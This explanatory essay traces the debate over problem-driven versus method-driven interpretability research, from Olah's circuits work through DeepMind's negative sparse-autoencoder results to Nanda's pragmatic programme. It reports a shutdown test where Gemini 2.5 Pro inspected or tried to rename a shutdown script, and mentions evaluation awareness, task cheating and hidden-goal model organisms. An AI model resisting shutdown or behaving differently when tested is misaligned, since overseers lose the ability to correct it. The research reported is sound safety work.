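# Problem-driven versus method-driven research in interpretability and alignment

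## Two ways to choose research, and Chris Olah's case for understanding first

In problem-driven AI safety research, researchers choose a problem first and then use whatever method solves it. In method-driven research, they develop a tool or technique first and look for uses as it improves. The choice has divided the field of mechanistic interpretability, whose researchers study a neural network's weights and internal activations to explain its behaviour. The weights are the network's millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which are set by training rather than by a programmer. In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind openly turned to problem-driven work.

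Suppose a company wants to know when a user is asking its chatbot for help with a weapon. A problem-driven team would collect examples of such requests, try a keyword filter, try a second language model that reads the conversation, and ship whichever catches the most requests with the fewest false alarms, even if that is the keyword filter. A method-driven team might begin with a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting a model's internal numbers into parts that people may be able to recognise. It would spend a year or two making the splitting cleaner and reducing the compute it needs, then check whether weapons requests, or anything else of interest, show up among the parts.

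The contrast is older than AI safety. In *Strong Inference* (1964), John Platt tried to explain why some sciences, especially molecular biology, moved much faster than others. He credited a routine of writing down several rival hypotheses, devising an experiment to rule out at least one of them, getting a clean result, and repeating the process with those that remain. He thought scientists who neglect this routine become "method-oriented" instead of "problem-oriented" and treat their equipment and surveys as ends in themselves. "The method-oriented man is shackled," he wrote, and he believed the cure was to repeatedly put aside old methods and learn new ones. He admired Pasteur, who changed problems every two or three years and repeatedly outdid specialists who knew far more than he did.

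Platt chose his examples selectively, and *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?*, a later assessment, records severe criticism of him for idealising certain fields. His meaning of "problem" also complicates applying his argument to AI. He meant a scientific question precise enough for an experiment to settle, and he defended biologists who studied DNA chains in a test tube against colleagues who looked down on such simplified systems. A researcher who spends a year on a toy network can therefore be problem-oriented in Platt's sense with no safety application in view, and much of the later dispute involves this difference between answering a scientific question and solving a safety problem.

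### What the tools do

When a network processes an image or text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. One can picture the list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Each number belongs roughly to one neuron. If every neuron stood for one concept, interpretability would be fairly easy.

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper also identifies a place where the mixing happens. One layer has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels, and the next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs. The paper calls this superposition. The network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction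 in activation space that overlaps a little with the others. This is possible because a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions but for exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. The scheme works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture. It makes the researcher's work harder, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations.

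Linear probes and steering vectors are simple tools that use directions without trying to resolve superposition. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to detect a property from activations. It computes $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is the list of activations, training chooses $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations, multiplied by some amount, while the model runs, to see how its behaviour changes. They often compute it by taking the average activations on texts that have some property and subtracting the average on texts that lack it. Researchers have to specify the property beforehand to use either tool.

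A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without the naming. It is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a dictionary direction of length one, and $f_i(x)$, which is never negative, is the strength with which item $i$ appears. Researchers call the items latents. The dictionary size $m$ is much larger than the number of entries in $x$, so there is room for concepts that the network has packed on top of one another. Training lowers the following loss, averaged over a great many activations:

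$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)$$

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the original. The second penalizes the total strength of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Some later versions cap the number of active latents instead. Researchers hope that each of the few latents left active matches a concept a person could name.

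A low loss is weak evidence that the latents match the model's concepts, since nothing in the formula refers to concepts. For example, a model might represent "red" and "square" separately, by perpendicular directions, each at strength 1 when a red square appears. Two latents, one for each direction, reproduce the activation perfectly with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "red square" latent along the diagonal also reproduces it perfectly, at strength $\sqrt{2}$, with a penalty of about 1.41. Training therefore favours the merged latent if the dictionary has room for it, even though the model represents the two concepts separately. The error term is also an average, so a dictionary can do well on common activations while missing a rare but important concept. Nor does a low loss show that the dictionary is useful, since the loss doesn't measure performance on a task or compare it with that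 of a plain probe.

### Olah's case

Chris Olah, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote *Zoom In* and later co-founded Anthropic, made the fullest early argument for understanding networks before asking what the understanding is for. He and his colleagues started from the history of the microscope. By their account, it saw little scientific use for around fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one, including the first picture of a cell. Biologists then had a new object to study, and cell biology was more than careful zoology. Olah and his colleagues asked what would happen if people gave single neurons, and even single weights, thousands of hours of the same kind of attention.

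The best example from Olah and his colleagues was a family of neurons that detect curves. Few claims about the inside of a neural network had been checked in so many separate ways. They showed the neurons synthetic curves, rotated images until one detector stopped firing and its neighbour started, and worked out the detection procedure from the weights. Then they set all the weights by hand, following their own explanation, and got detectors that closely mimicked the originals.

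Olah and his colleagues wanted such work to find the truth. Others proposed judging interpretability by benchmarks or user studies, but Olah's group objected in *Zoom In* that these standards tend to reward useful methods over true statements. They preferred the standard of natural science. Anyone who understands a small circuit of neurons should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited, and a wrong prediction refutes the explanation. They acknowledged the drawback that claims about circuits cover far less than claims about what a whole model does.

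The microscope is a slightly unfair example, because it succeeded and people rarely discuss the instruments that failed. The 2020 evidence also came from image networks, and the group described its evidence that the same features recur across networks as anecdotal. But the work on curve detectors showed that at least some parts of a network have an explanation that holds up under rigorous testing, which many researchers doubted at the time.

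Three years later, in *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) explained why one might start with tiny parts of a network when the questions people care about are large. He argued that it is easy to fool oneself about networks. Someone who looks for a particular thing from the top down will usually find support for it, because so much of the computation correlates with it. In his example, a layer may contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes but none yet for a head. A linear probe for dog heads trained on that layer will still seem to find a dog-head detector, because the pieces together predict heads very well. The probe is good enough for a team that only wants to flag pictures of dogs, but it will mislead a team that wants to know what the model represents or whether the detector will hold up on strange pictures.

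Olah put superposition first on his list because it blocked nearly everything else. In image networks, his groups had found larger patterns, such as families of features that differ only in orientation or colour, which gave some hope of finding order among millions of features. In language models, superposition hid these patterns. He hoped that once superposition was solved, researchers could map the larger structures and apply what they learned from one model to others.

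The application to safety was more distant. People would like to be able to claim that a model will never lie to them or never manipulate them, but machine learning has no good way to support such claims. Its usual tests measure average performance on familiar kinds of input, while a claim that a model will never do something must hold in the worst case, on inputs nobody has tried. A complete list of a model's features would be finite, so researchers could go through it and might be able to reason about everything the model could do. Olah called this idea vague and highly speculative, and said it had a significant chance of not working. He was also uneasy about having other AI systems do this work, since people would then have to trust those systems.

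People disagree about whether this programme is method-driven. Olah and those who agree with him see the lack of understanding of the models as the problem, and the SAE as a means of solving it. The order of events supports their view. In 2020, *Zoom In* described neurons with several meanings as a major obstacle but did not settle on a remedy. It suggested that one might "unfold" a network into pure features, or train networks that never mix concepts. Anthropic turned to dictionary learning, the technique behind SAEs, afterwards. Researchers who keep the same question and change tools to answer it pass Platt's test.

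However, they do not work backwards from a particular safety failure, and Olah chose this approach deliberately. He argued that interpretability had no settled paradigm, and that researchers would gather better observations by following their curiosity and taste than by "explicit back-chaining from safety goals". So the programme is driven by scientific problems rather than safety problems. "Method-driven" better describes researchers who took up SAEs because they were available and then looked for uses for them.

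### RLHF, one tool from two ends

Training methods have the same ambiguity. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. Usually, people compare pairs of outputs, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Companies use RLHF to turn raw language models into helpful assistants, and an engineer can spend a career improving it without thinking about catastrophe.

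Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, came to it through long-term concerns about alignment. By his 2023 account, he had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions and train it towards the ones they judged well. He also expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people are bad at judging distant consequences and a system might behave well until it could do damage too fast for anyone to correct. He had remedies in mind, such as letting the human judges use AI assistants. But most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they took no interest in the deeper difficulties. Christiano built the basic version to get people working on its flaws. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but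 his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would make a more compelling demonstration.

This is Christiano's own recollection, and he has a stake in the story, though he had been writing about the approach for two years before that project began. Critics answered that, whatever he intended, RLHF made AI products more profitable. One critic credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and estimated that this success brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought this estimate was far too high, and guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He did agree that improving RLHF does not automatically count as alignment work, and that the researcher needs to argue that it addresses some important failure. That gives a practical way to tell the two approaches apart when the code is identical. Only someone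 working on Christiano's problem would drop RLHF on learning of something that solved the problem better.

### The early objections

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists problems for the wider machine-learning community and gives interpretability no heading of its own. It does call for tools to inspect models for hidden abilities, suggests predicting a model's capabilities from its weights alone, and proposes planting known flaws in models to check that detection methods can find them. Dan Hendrycks explained in the *Alignment Newsletter* that he and his co-authors had avoided a broad call for interpretability in favour of specific problems about transparency, which they considered more tractable and more neglected. This is an early statement of the problem-driven position in nearly its modern form, and it leaves room for interpretability wherever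 a named problem needs it.

Stephen Casper of MIT, who was less patient, began a series of twelve posts in February 2023 called *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, on the gap between how much interpretability research there was and how much of it engineers could use. If the research was meant to help align very capable systems, he asked, shouldn't it already be producing tools that help more with real problems?

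That August, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) extended Casper's criticisms in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He argued mainly that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, one can probably do better without it. One example, taken from Casper, was the safety filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion, which measured how similar each picture was to a list of forbidden concepts. Interpretability had offered no more convenient method. If Google DeepMind ever announced that it had caught a language model deceiving people, Segerie expected that it would have found the deception mostly through ordinary prompting.

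Segerie also criticised Olah's hope of enumerating features. He argued that inspecting a feature that responds to guns will not reveal whether the system is dangerous or just good at spotting guns. Dangerous properties such as the ability to hack belong to the whole system, much as a substance's danger depends on how its atoms combine. He also thought the rate at which newcomers were joining the field was hard to justify. At one training programme for safety researchers in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability. He wanted people to work back from disaster scenarios and ask at each step what would help.

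In comments under Segerie's post, Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, said he thought bottom-up interpretability would have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful at all. He estimated that a full explanation of a model with a trillion weights would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. The well-known work on curve detectors explained about half of the relevant loss. Because the last stretch of performance takes by far the most training, he reckoned that this probably amounted to explaining well under a tenth of what the network had learned there.

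Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, gave the best reply in the same discussion. He thought Segerie was applying the wrong kind of reasoning to new science. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. He wrote that people worried about AI spend too much effort reasoning back from the end state they want and too little looking for research that gives useful feedback now. He granted that too many junior researchers had probably gone into interpretability.

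Segerie anticipated the astronomy argument and thought it too general. He was right on that narrow point, because the argument could be used to defend any basic research, with no deadline for when it should prove useful. Ngo's more specific claim is harder to dismiss. He held that interpretability was the clearest bet anyone had for a principled understanding of deep learning, and that designers must know what goes on inside a system to make it safe by design, as Segerie wanted. Segerie's alternatives, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, do not provide that knowledge.

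Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind took a position between them. He too declined to work backward very far from a final use, because he thought it very hard to predict what years of further work would make possible. But he had become more interested in trying interpretability on downstream tasks, which can be stated without mentioning interpretability, such as fixing a fault in a model. He did not necessarily expect it to beat other methods yet. His reason was that a task "keeps you honest", since researchers who have misunderstood the model will fail at it. He conceded that such work might make less progress on superposition than work aimed at it directly.

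SAEs then improved faster than Segerie had thought possible. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that this had moved him towards thinking the programme was feasible. He still could not name one mechanistic technique that outperformed older, simpler methods on a realistic task with a goal beyond interpretability itself.

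## Testing sparse autoencoders against simpler methods, 2024 to spring 2025

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). He had worked under Olah at Anthropic and entered the field hoping that people might understand networks completely, or nearly so. Two papers on SAEs in late 2023 seemed to offer a way to do this. Nanda described what followed as "a bit of a craze" in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

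Nanda's team judged its SAEs mainly by how closely they reproduced a model's activations and how few latents they needed to do it. The SAEs kept improving on those measures, but other results were less consistent. In Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Nanda and his colleague Arthur Conmy reported that a single latent for anger steered the small language model GPT-2 XL better than an existing steering vector did, but a similar attempt with weddings gave mixed results.

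Nanda grew more pessimistic about fully understanding models in mid-2024, according to his profile at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. By the end of the year he had given a conference talk, *Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), on how well SAEs worked and their biggest problems. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), his team called its choice of measures a tactical error. Perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody expected to achieve it, and nobody knew how a somewhat smaller reconstruction error would be useful.

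### The harmful-intent experiment

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, published on 26 March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues looked for a downstream task instead. They reasoned that if SAEs could ever help with something as hard as spotting a deceptive model, SAEs should already make something new possible. An SAE method that worked differently from the standard one and came close to its performance would have encouraged them, even without beating it.

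The team chose the task of training a probe that still works on data unlike its training data, because they thought SAEs had an advantage there. A probe can learn the property it is supposed to detect, but it can also learn cues that accompany that property only in the training set. An ordinary linear probe, which the team called dense, puts a weight on every number in the activations, so it can easily pick up faint misleading cues. A sparse probe may use only a few SAE latents. If those latents stand for real concepts, such as danger or violence, the probe should have to rely on the concepts that matter, and these should still matter when the prompts change.

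The property was harmful intent in a user's prompt, whether or not the model went along with it. For training, the team took harmful requests from the public dataset HarmBench and harmless instructions from another, Alpaca. To make both kinds harder to recognise, they added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to stop a model from refusing, to harmful requests and put harmful-sounding text inside innocent instructions, such as a request to count its words. The out-of-distribution test used other source datasets, two jailbreaks that the probes had never seen, and new innocent instructions. In total, there were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 in-distribution validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. All the activations came from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with about nine billion weights.

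Smith and colleagues scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution, far better than the team had expected of any method.

The best single latents could not fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 latents did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of the prediction. The team wondered whether its SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, since their training text came from the base model's training data. Fine-tuning them on chats closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chats did about as well.

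The team also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, with no limit on how many latents could contribute. On test prompts from the training distribution, these probes had an AUROC 0.0018 lower than probes on the original activations. Out of distribution, the gap was 0.048, or 0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE. So the reconstruction had dropped information that mattered mainly out of distribution.

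Nanda's guess was that the SAE had a number of concepts related to harmful intent but none that matched it. An invented example shows why this would sink a one-latent probe. Suppose harmful requests come in ten equally common kinds, such as fraud, weapons and hacking, and the dictionary has a clean latent for each, active on that kind and on nothing else. A probe that may use only the fraud latent ranks fraudulent requests above every harmless prompt. It gives the other nine tenths of harmful requests a score of zero, the same as it gives harmless prompts, so there it can only guess. Its AUROC is

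$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55.$$

A probe that uses all ten latents reaches 1.0. But if the out-of-distribution test contains an eleventh kind of harmful request, such as blackmail, the probe does no better than chance on those prompts. A dense probe can do better if harmful requests of every kind also shift the activations slightly in a shared direction for which the dictionary has no latent.

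Nobody knows whether Gemma 2 works like this. Smith and colleagues thought several problems were probably occurring together. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. The SAE may also have learned the right concepts badly or missed some, which better training might fix. And it may have represented the misleading cues as neatly as the real ones, in which case making the probe sparse would not favor the real ones. After the experiment, they were much less sure that even an ideal SAE should do best in this comparison.

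SAEs did help the team clean the data. In an early run, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team found that the harmless set included questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, and doubted that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, short of reading through the data. This complicates the result a little, since the dense probe would presumably have learned the same cues and done worse on new prompts if the team had not removed them.

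### A larger test on 113 datasets

A single task may just be a bad one for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 113 datasets that each pose a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The group worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Nanda was the senior author and Rajamanoharan an adviser, so the study is not fully independent of the earlier one, but its design was different.

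They compared SAE probes on 16 or 128 latents with five standard methods applied directly to the activations: logistic regression (the ordinary linear probe), regression on a reduced set of dimensions, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The comparison imitated a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that scores best on validation data, and applies it to the test data. They ran this procedure with and without SAE probes. If SAEs were useful, including them should have raised the test score.

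With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers had expected little gain there, because an SAE loses some information and a dense probe already works well with enough data. They hoped for more in four harder tests, in which they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, flipped up to half of the training labels, or tested on data of a different kind from the training data. In the last two, the validation data would have misled a practitioner choosing between probes, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAE probes gave no meaningful overall advantage in any of the four.

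In one failure, a single latent used to detect the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English test sentences but 0.64 after the group translated them into French, because the latent was not active on the French phrase. Its label described it as detecting mentions of living rooms, which was true only for some languages.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels, who had wanted SAEs to win, described several early successes that disappeared when they put more effort into the baselines. SAE probes also seemed to win on some noisy datasets, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers stopped choosing the best method by its test score, which a practitioner wouldn't know in advance.

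SAE probes also appeared to gain from using the whole prompt. In the main tests, every probe used only the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word), and SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the SAE win rate rose to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. The rate fell to 8.7% once the group added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to.

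Ordinary probes could also expose the flaws that SAEs had revealed in datasets. One latent picked out ungrammatical sentences that a well-known grammar dataset labels as correct, but an ordinary probe could find them too. Another latent revealed that the AI-written texts in a different dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The group could find the same flaw by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it was most active. SAEs still had some advantages. The single latent was more accurate than the ordinary probe on the mislabelled sentences, and the work was easier because a public website already had descriptions of the latents. Kantamneni and Engels also thought their probe method would miss a misleading cue that was only the second or third most important.

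The group also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Over that period, researchers had reduced the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, but performance on the probing tasks rose only slightly, and the trend was not statistically significant. This was perhaps the most awkward result for people who had spent a year lowering reconstruction error, since it suggested that their measure of progress had little to do with usefulness.

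### What Google DeepMind decided

Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They would keep SAEs as one tool among others and study differences between versions of a model, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. They said that SAEs were not useless and that others should keep studying them, but speculated that the field had put too much effort into them. Nanda later admitted to writing the announcement "slightly provocatively" to help shift the field, and said that people often misread it as a claim that SAEs don't work.

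The team found its probing results disheartening, but not enough on their own to justify the change. Other groups had reported failures at the same time. Farrell and colleagues found that SAEs did worse than existing methods at making a model unlearn knowledge about bioweapons. Wu and colleagues found that simple methods beat SAEs at steering, though a later paper disputed this result. SAEs had beaten proper baselines mostly on narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text searches. The latents also had known defects. For example, a latent that seems to represent "starts with E" may not activate on "elephant", because the dictionary has a separate elephant latent that already carries that information.

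The computing power and storage that SAEs required also influenced the decision. To release a set of open SAEs for Gemma 2, Nanda's team had used roughly as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3, and about 20 petabytes of storage. The team thought the field's large investment in SAEs had made most sense while they might transform the rest of interpretability, which it no longer expected. It would consider returning to them if someone made progress on their core defects or found an especially promising direction.

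Smith and colleagues acknowledged that it is hard to draw conclusions from a few tasks. A failure may mean that they chose the wrong task, and a success may not carry over to other tasks. They wrote of their own project, "We have a hammer and are looking for a nail." The harmful-intent experiment was therefore method-driven in origin, though it included a test that the method could fail.

### Sam Marks's objection

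Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought sparse probing was indeed the wrong problem to test SAEs on. In an exchange with Nanda on X that Marks copied under the announcement, he argued that sparse probing does not test whether an SAE breaks activations down well. An SAE could split them perfectly into human concepts, with nothing missing, and a probe on a few of its latents might still generalise no better than a dense probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and he had never seen a strong reason to expect that they would.

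He also thought the team was wrong to blame only SAEs. By his definition, interpretability has to use human understanding of what goes on inside a model. Someone who uses a linear probe only to sort prompts has understood nothing about the model, so the probe is a method from outside interpretability. Losing to it, he argued, should lower one's opinion of interpretability as a whole.

Nanda replied that the probing result was only one reason he had changed his mind, alongside the other failed tasks, the defects in the latents and the shortage of convincing successes. He thought that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find uses for them. He would have been content with a probe that did slightly worse than the dense one, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAE had not learned the right concepts. Marks accepted much of this evidence but still thought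 some of it counted against the whole field. Conmy, who had worked on the experiment, said he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general.

Marks is right about the sparse probes. In the invented example above, the latents are flawless, and the ten-latent probe still fails on blackmail. His objection is weaker against the probes on reconstructions, which had no limit on the number of latents. Those probes would have performed just as well with a perfect SAE, so the loss of 0.048 is evidence that these particular SAEs left something out.

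The two men disagreed less than their argument suggests. Marks had long believed that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a rough and partial understanding should already be useful. He treated SAEs as a fancy way of clustering activations and was content with that. He conceded that people who, like Olah, had wanted a complete and accurate list of a model's features probably needed to change their views substantially.

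Marks set out his alternative in two later posts. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* he asked researchers to show that their methods beat the best rivals from outside interpretability in a "fair fight", with the same data and access, even on a toy task. In *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* he tried to identify where interpretability could win. Where people can see a model misbehaving, he expected ordinary training to fix the problem at least as well. He saw an opening for interpretability where the behaviour or the available data cannot reveal the problem. For example, a hospital might have pneumonia X-rays from one site and healthy X-rays from another, so that a classifier learns to recognise the site rather than the disease. A model might fail to report that it cheated on a coding task, even though it has that information. Or a model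 might behave well on every test anyone can devise but be disposed to do harm when it gets the chance.

Marks's best demonstration used short biographies of professors and nurses in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. A classifier trained on these learns to rely on gender. Marks and his colleagues found the parts of the model that responded to gender, switched them off, and got a classifier that relied on profession, without using any biographies of male nurses. He later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training works about as well. Marks said he would worry that his method was just an elaborate way of deleting words until someone found a task where it worked and deletion didn't. Another commenter doubted that the problem would come up much in practice, since anyone willing to put that much effort into interpretability could use it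 to improve the data instead.

Marks acknowledged that he was starting from the tools and asking which problems suited them. He thought this was appropriate here, but called it "a bit of an odd exercise".

### Amodei's target

In April 2025, a month after the Google DeepMind announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, restated the larger goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI that would probably reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Much like Marks, he reasoned that if the worry is that a model deceives people, its behaviour is poor evidence, and people need an independent way to look inside it.

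Amodei was much more hopeful about SAEs than Nanda had become. Anthropic had used them to find over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and had begun to trace how features combine. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" leads to "Texas" and then to "Austin". Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be at most about 3% of them. He did not discuss the comparisons with linear probes. He acknowledged that there was still a gap between this knowledge and practical value, and pointed to an exercise in which one group at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

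Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable MRI for AI within five to ten years. Anthropic's formal goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He set the earlier date because he feared that AI would advance too fast for the longer timeline, and thought that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

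## Neel Nanda's argument for starting from the problem, 2025

In his September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda said he used to see a small chance that interpretability would be an enormous deal, and now saw a high chance that it would be "a medium big deal". He no longer thought anyone would understand a network well enough to rule out deception, because the deception could always be in the part nobody had explained. He didn't expect any other field to offer such a guarantee either, and thought a method that caught deception fairly reliably would still be very useful.

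He had also become stricter about evidence. For an earlier paper, he had tested a hypothesis about how a model worked and found what looked like good support, but later research showed that the hypothesis was partly wrong. Experienced researchers often disagree about what such an experiment shows, so he had come to prefer results on real tasks. If a team with a new tool finds a model's hidden goal faster than teams without it, the tool is doing something real, even if the team has missed some details.

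His team had moved to research of this kind over the previous year, and that December it set out the programme in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The overall aim is a good outcome from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The team had previously focused mainly on fully understanding models, and the obstacles to that remained. SAEs had a substantial reconstruction error that showed no sign of going away. Larger SAEs found concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so the error was not just noise. When researchers disabled part of a model to learn what that part did, other parts could compensate and obscure the result. The newest models were even harder to understand because they reason at length and use outside tools.

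Researchers also had more to study. By 2025, models clearly showed evaluation awareness, meaning they recognized when they were being tested. Researchers had previously discussed this mostly as a theoretical possibility. Models also cheated on tasks and showed hints of scheming. Researchers had become better at making "model organisms", which are models they train to have a dangerous property such as a hidden goal. Because they know what they planted, they can check whether a tool finds it.

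Nanda's team called reverse-engineering networks one bet among several. It did not want everyone to stop, but thought the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good elsewhere. More controversially, it wanted to judge ambitious work by results on tasks too, instead of by reconstruction error. The team accepts a successful prediction as a task, so its position is closer to Olah's than it sounds. For example, if a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. Olah also wanted explanations to survive such tests, but he did not ask for each one to serve a safety goal.

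### From a goal to a task

The team's procedure begins with a theory of change, an account of how the work could help AGI go well. Suppose developers need to know how well aligned a future model is before they release it. The researcher picks a stepping-stone goal, which the team calls the North Star, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the researcher needs a proxy task on a current one. This might be to find a behaviour that depends on evaluation awareness and suppress it. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would convince the researcher that the North Star was closer.

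In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the new programme, Nanda (2025) added that the problem should suit the skills of interpretability researchers. They know how to work with activations and have practice investigating why a model did something when several explanations fit.

After choosing the task, the researcher tries the simplest methods first: prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, linear probes, steering vectors and prefilling, which makes the model continue an answer that begins with words such as "My secret plan is". The team recommends spending a few days on these before trying anything elaborate, and admits to a bias towards fancy techniques. It advises developing a new method only after the standard ones have failed, starting from what went wrong and comparing the new method with the old ones on the same task. The team welcomes even a very complicated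 method if it outperforms them.

In a focused project, the proxy task guides the work from the start. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom Nanda's team supervised, wanted to control what a model learns when its training data contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove, a problem Marks had studied with biographies of professors and nurses. Their proxy task was to stop a model from learning a cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the activation directions for the unwanted concept during training.

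In an exploratory project, researchers follow their curiosity and turn to a task at the end. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model it came from. The models differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider a step. The base model could also do this fairly well when given the "Wait". Venhoff and Arcuschin guessed that reasoning training mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

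Nanda's team sets a time limit on such exploration, usually two weeks, and recommends at most one extension. At the end, researchers look for a task that would show whether they have found something real, and drop the approach if they can't find one. They may choose the task to fit what they found, but they should state the result without interpretability concepts. For example, "steering with this vector increases blackmail" is better evidence than "this latent seems to represent evaluation awareness". The team also advises exploring realistic models, because an artificial one may have quirks that no other model shares.

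### Gemini and the shutdown script

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had reported that some models sabotage a script about to shut them down. For Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Nanda's team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A user asks the model to solve maths problems, requesting each one with a command. After the third request, a message warns that the next request will shut the machine down. If the model makes that request, it can't submit its answers.

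The team counted a run as compliant only if Gemini made the next request immediately, so even looking around the file system counted as resistance. Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the user's instructions warned of a possible shutdown and told the model to allow it, compliance rose to 84%. In the other runs, Gemini took actions such as inspecting the shutdown script or trying to rename it.

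The team began by reading the reasoning that Gemini wrote before it acted, and never needed to look at activations. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, it had written about needing to finish the maths or save its progress. The team therefore suspected that the two instructions conflicted, and changed the prompt to give shutdown priority over everything else. Gemini then complied in all 1,000 runs. It still complied every time when the team added that the shutdown would wipe the model and that a newer one would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting under the new prompts, and all three models complied with the original instructions when the shutdown came after the maths.

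This is good evidence about why Gemini behaved as it did in this test, but weaker evidence about models in general. Even for Gemini, no failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Palisade's clearer prompts had reduced resistance without eliminating it, and Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which are designed for coding, occasionally resisted even with the DeepMind team's wording. Nanda's team could not investigate these closed models, but guessed that models specialised in coding might treat the script as a puzzle to solve.

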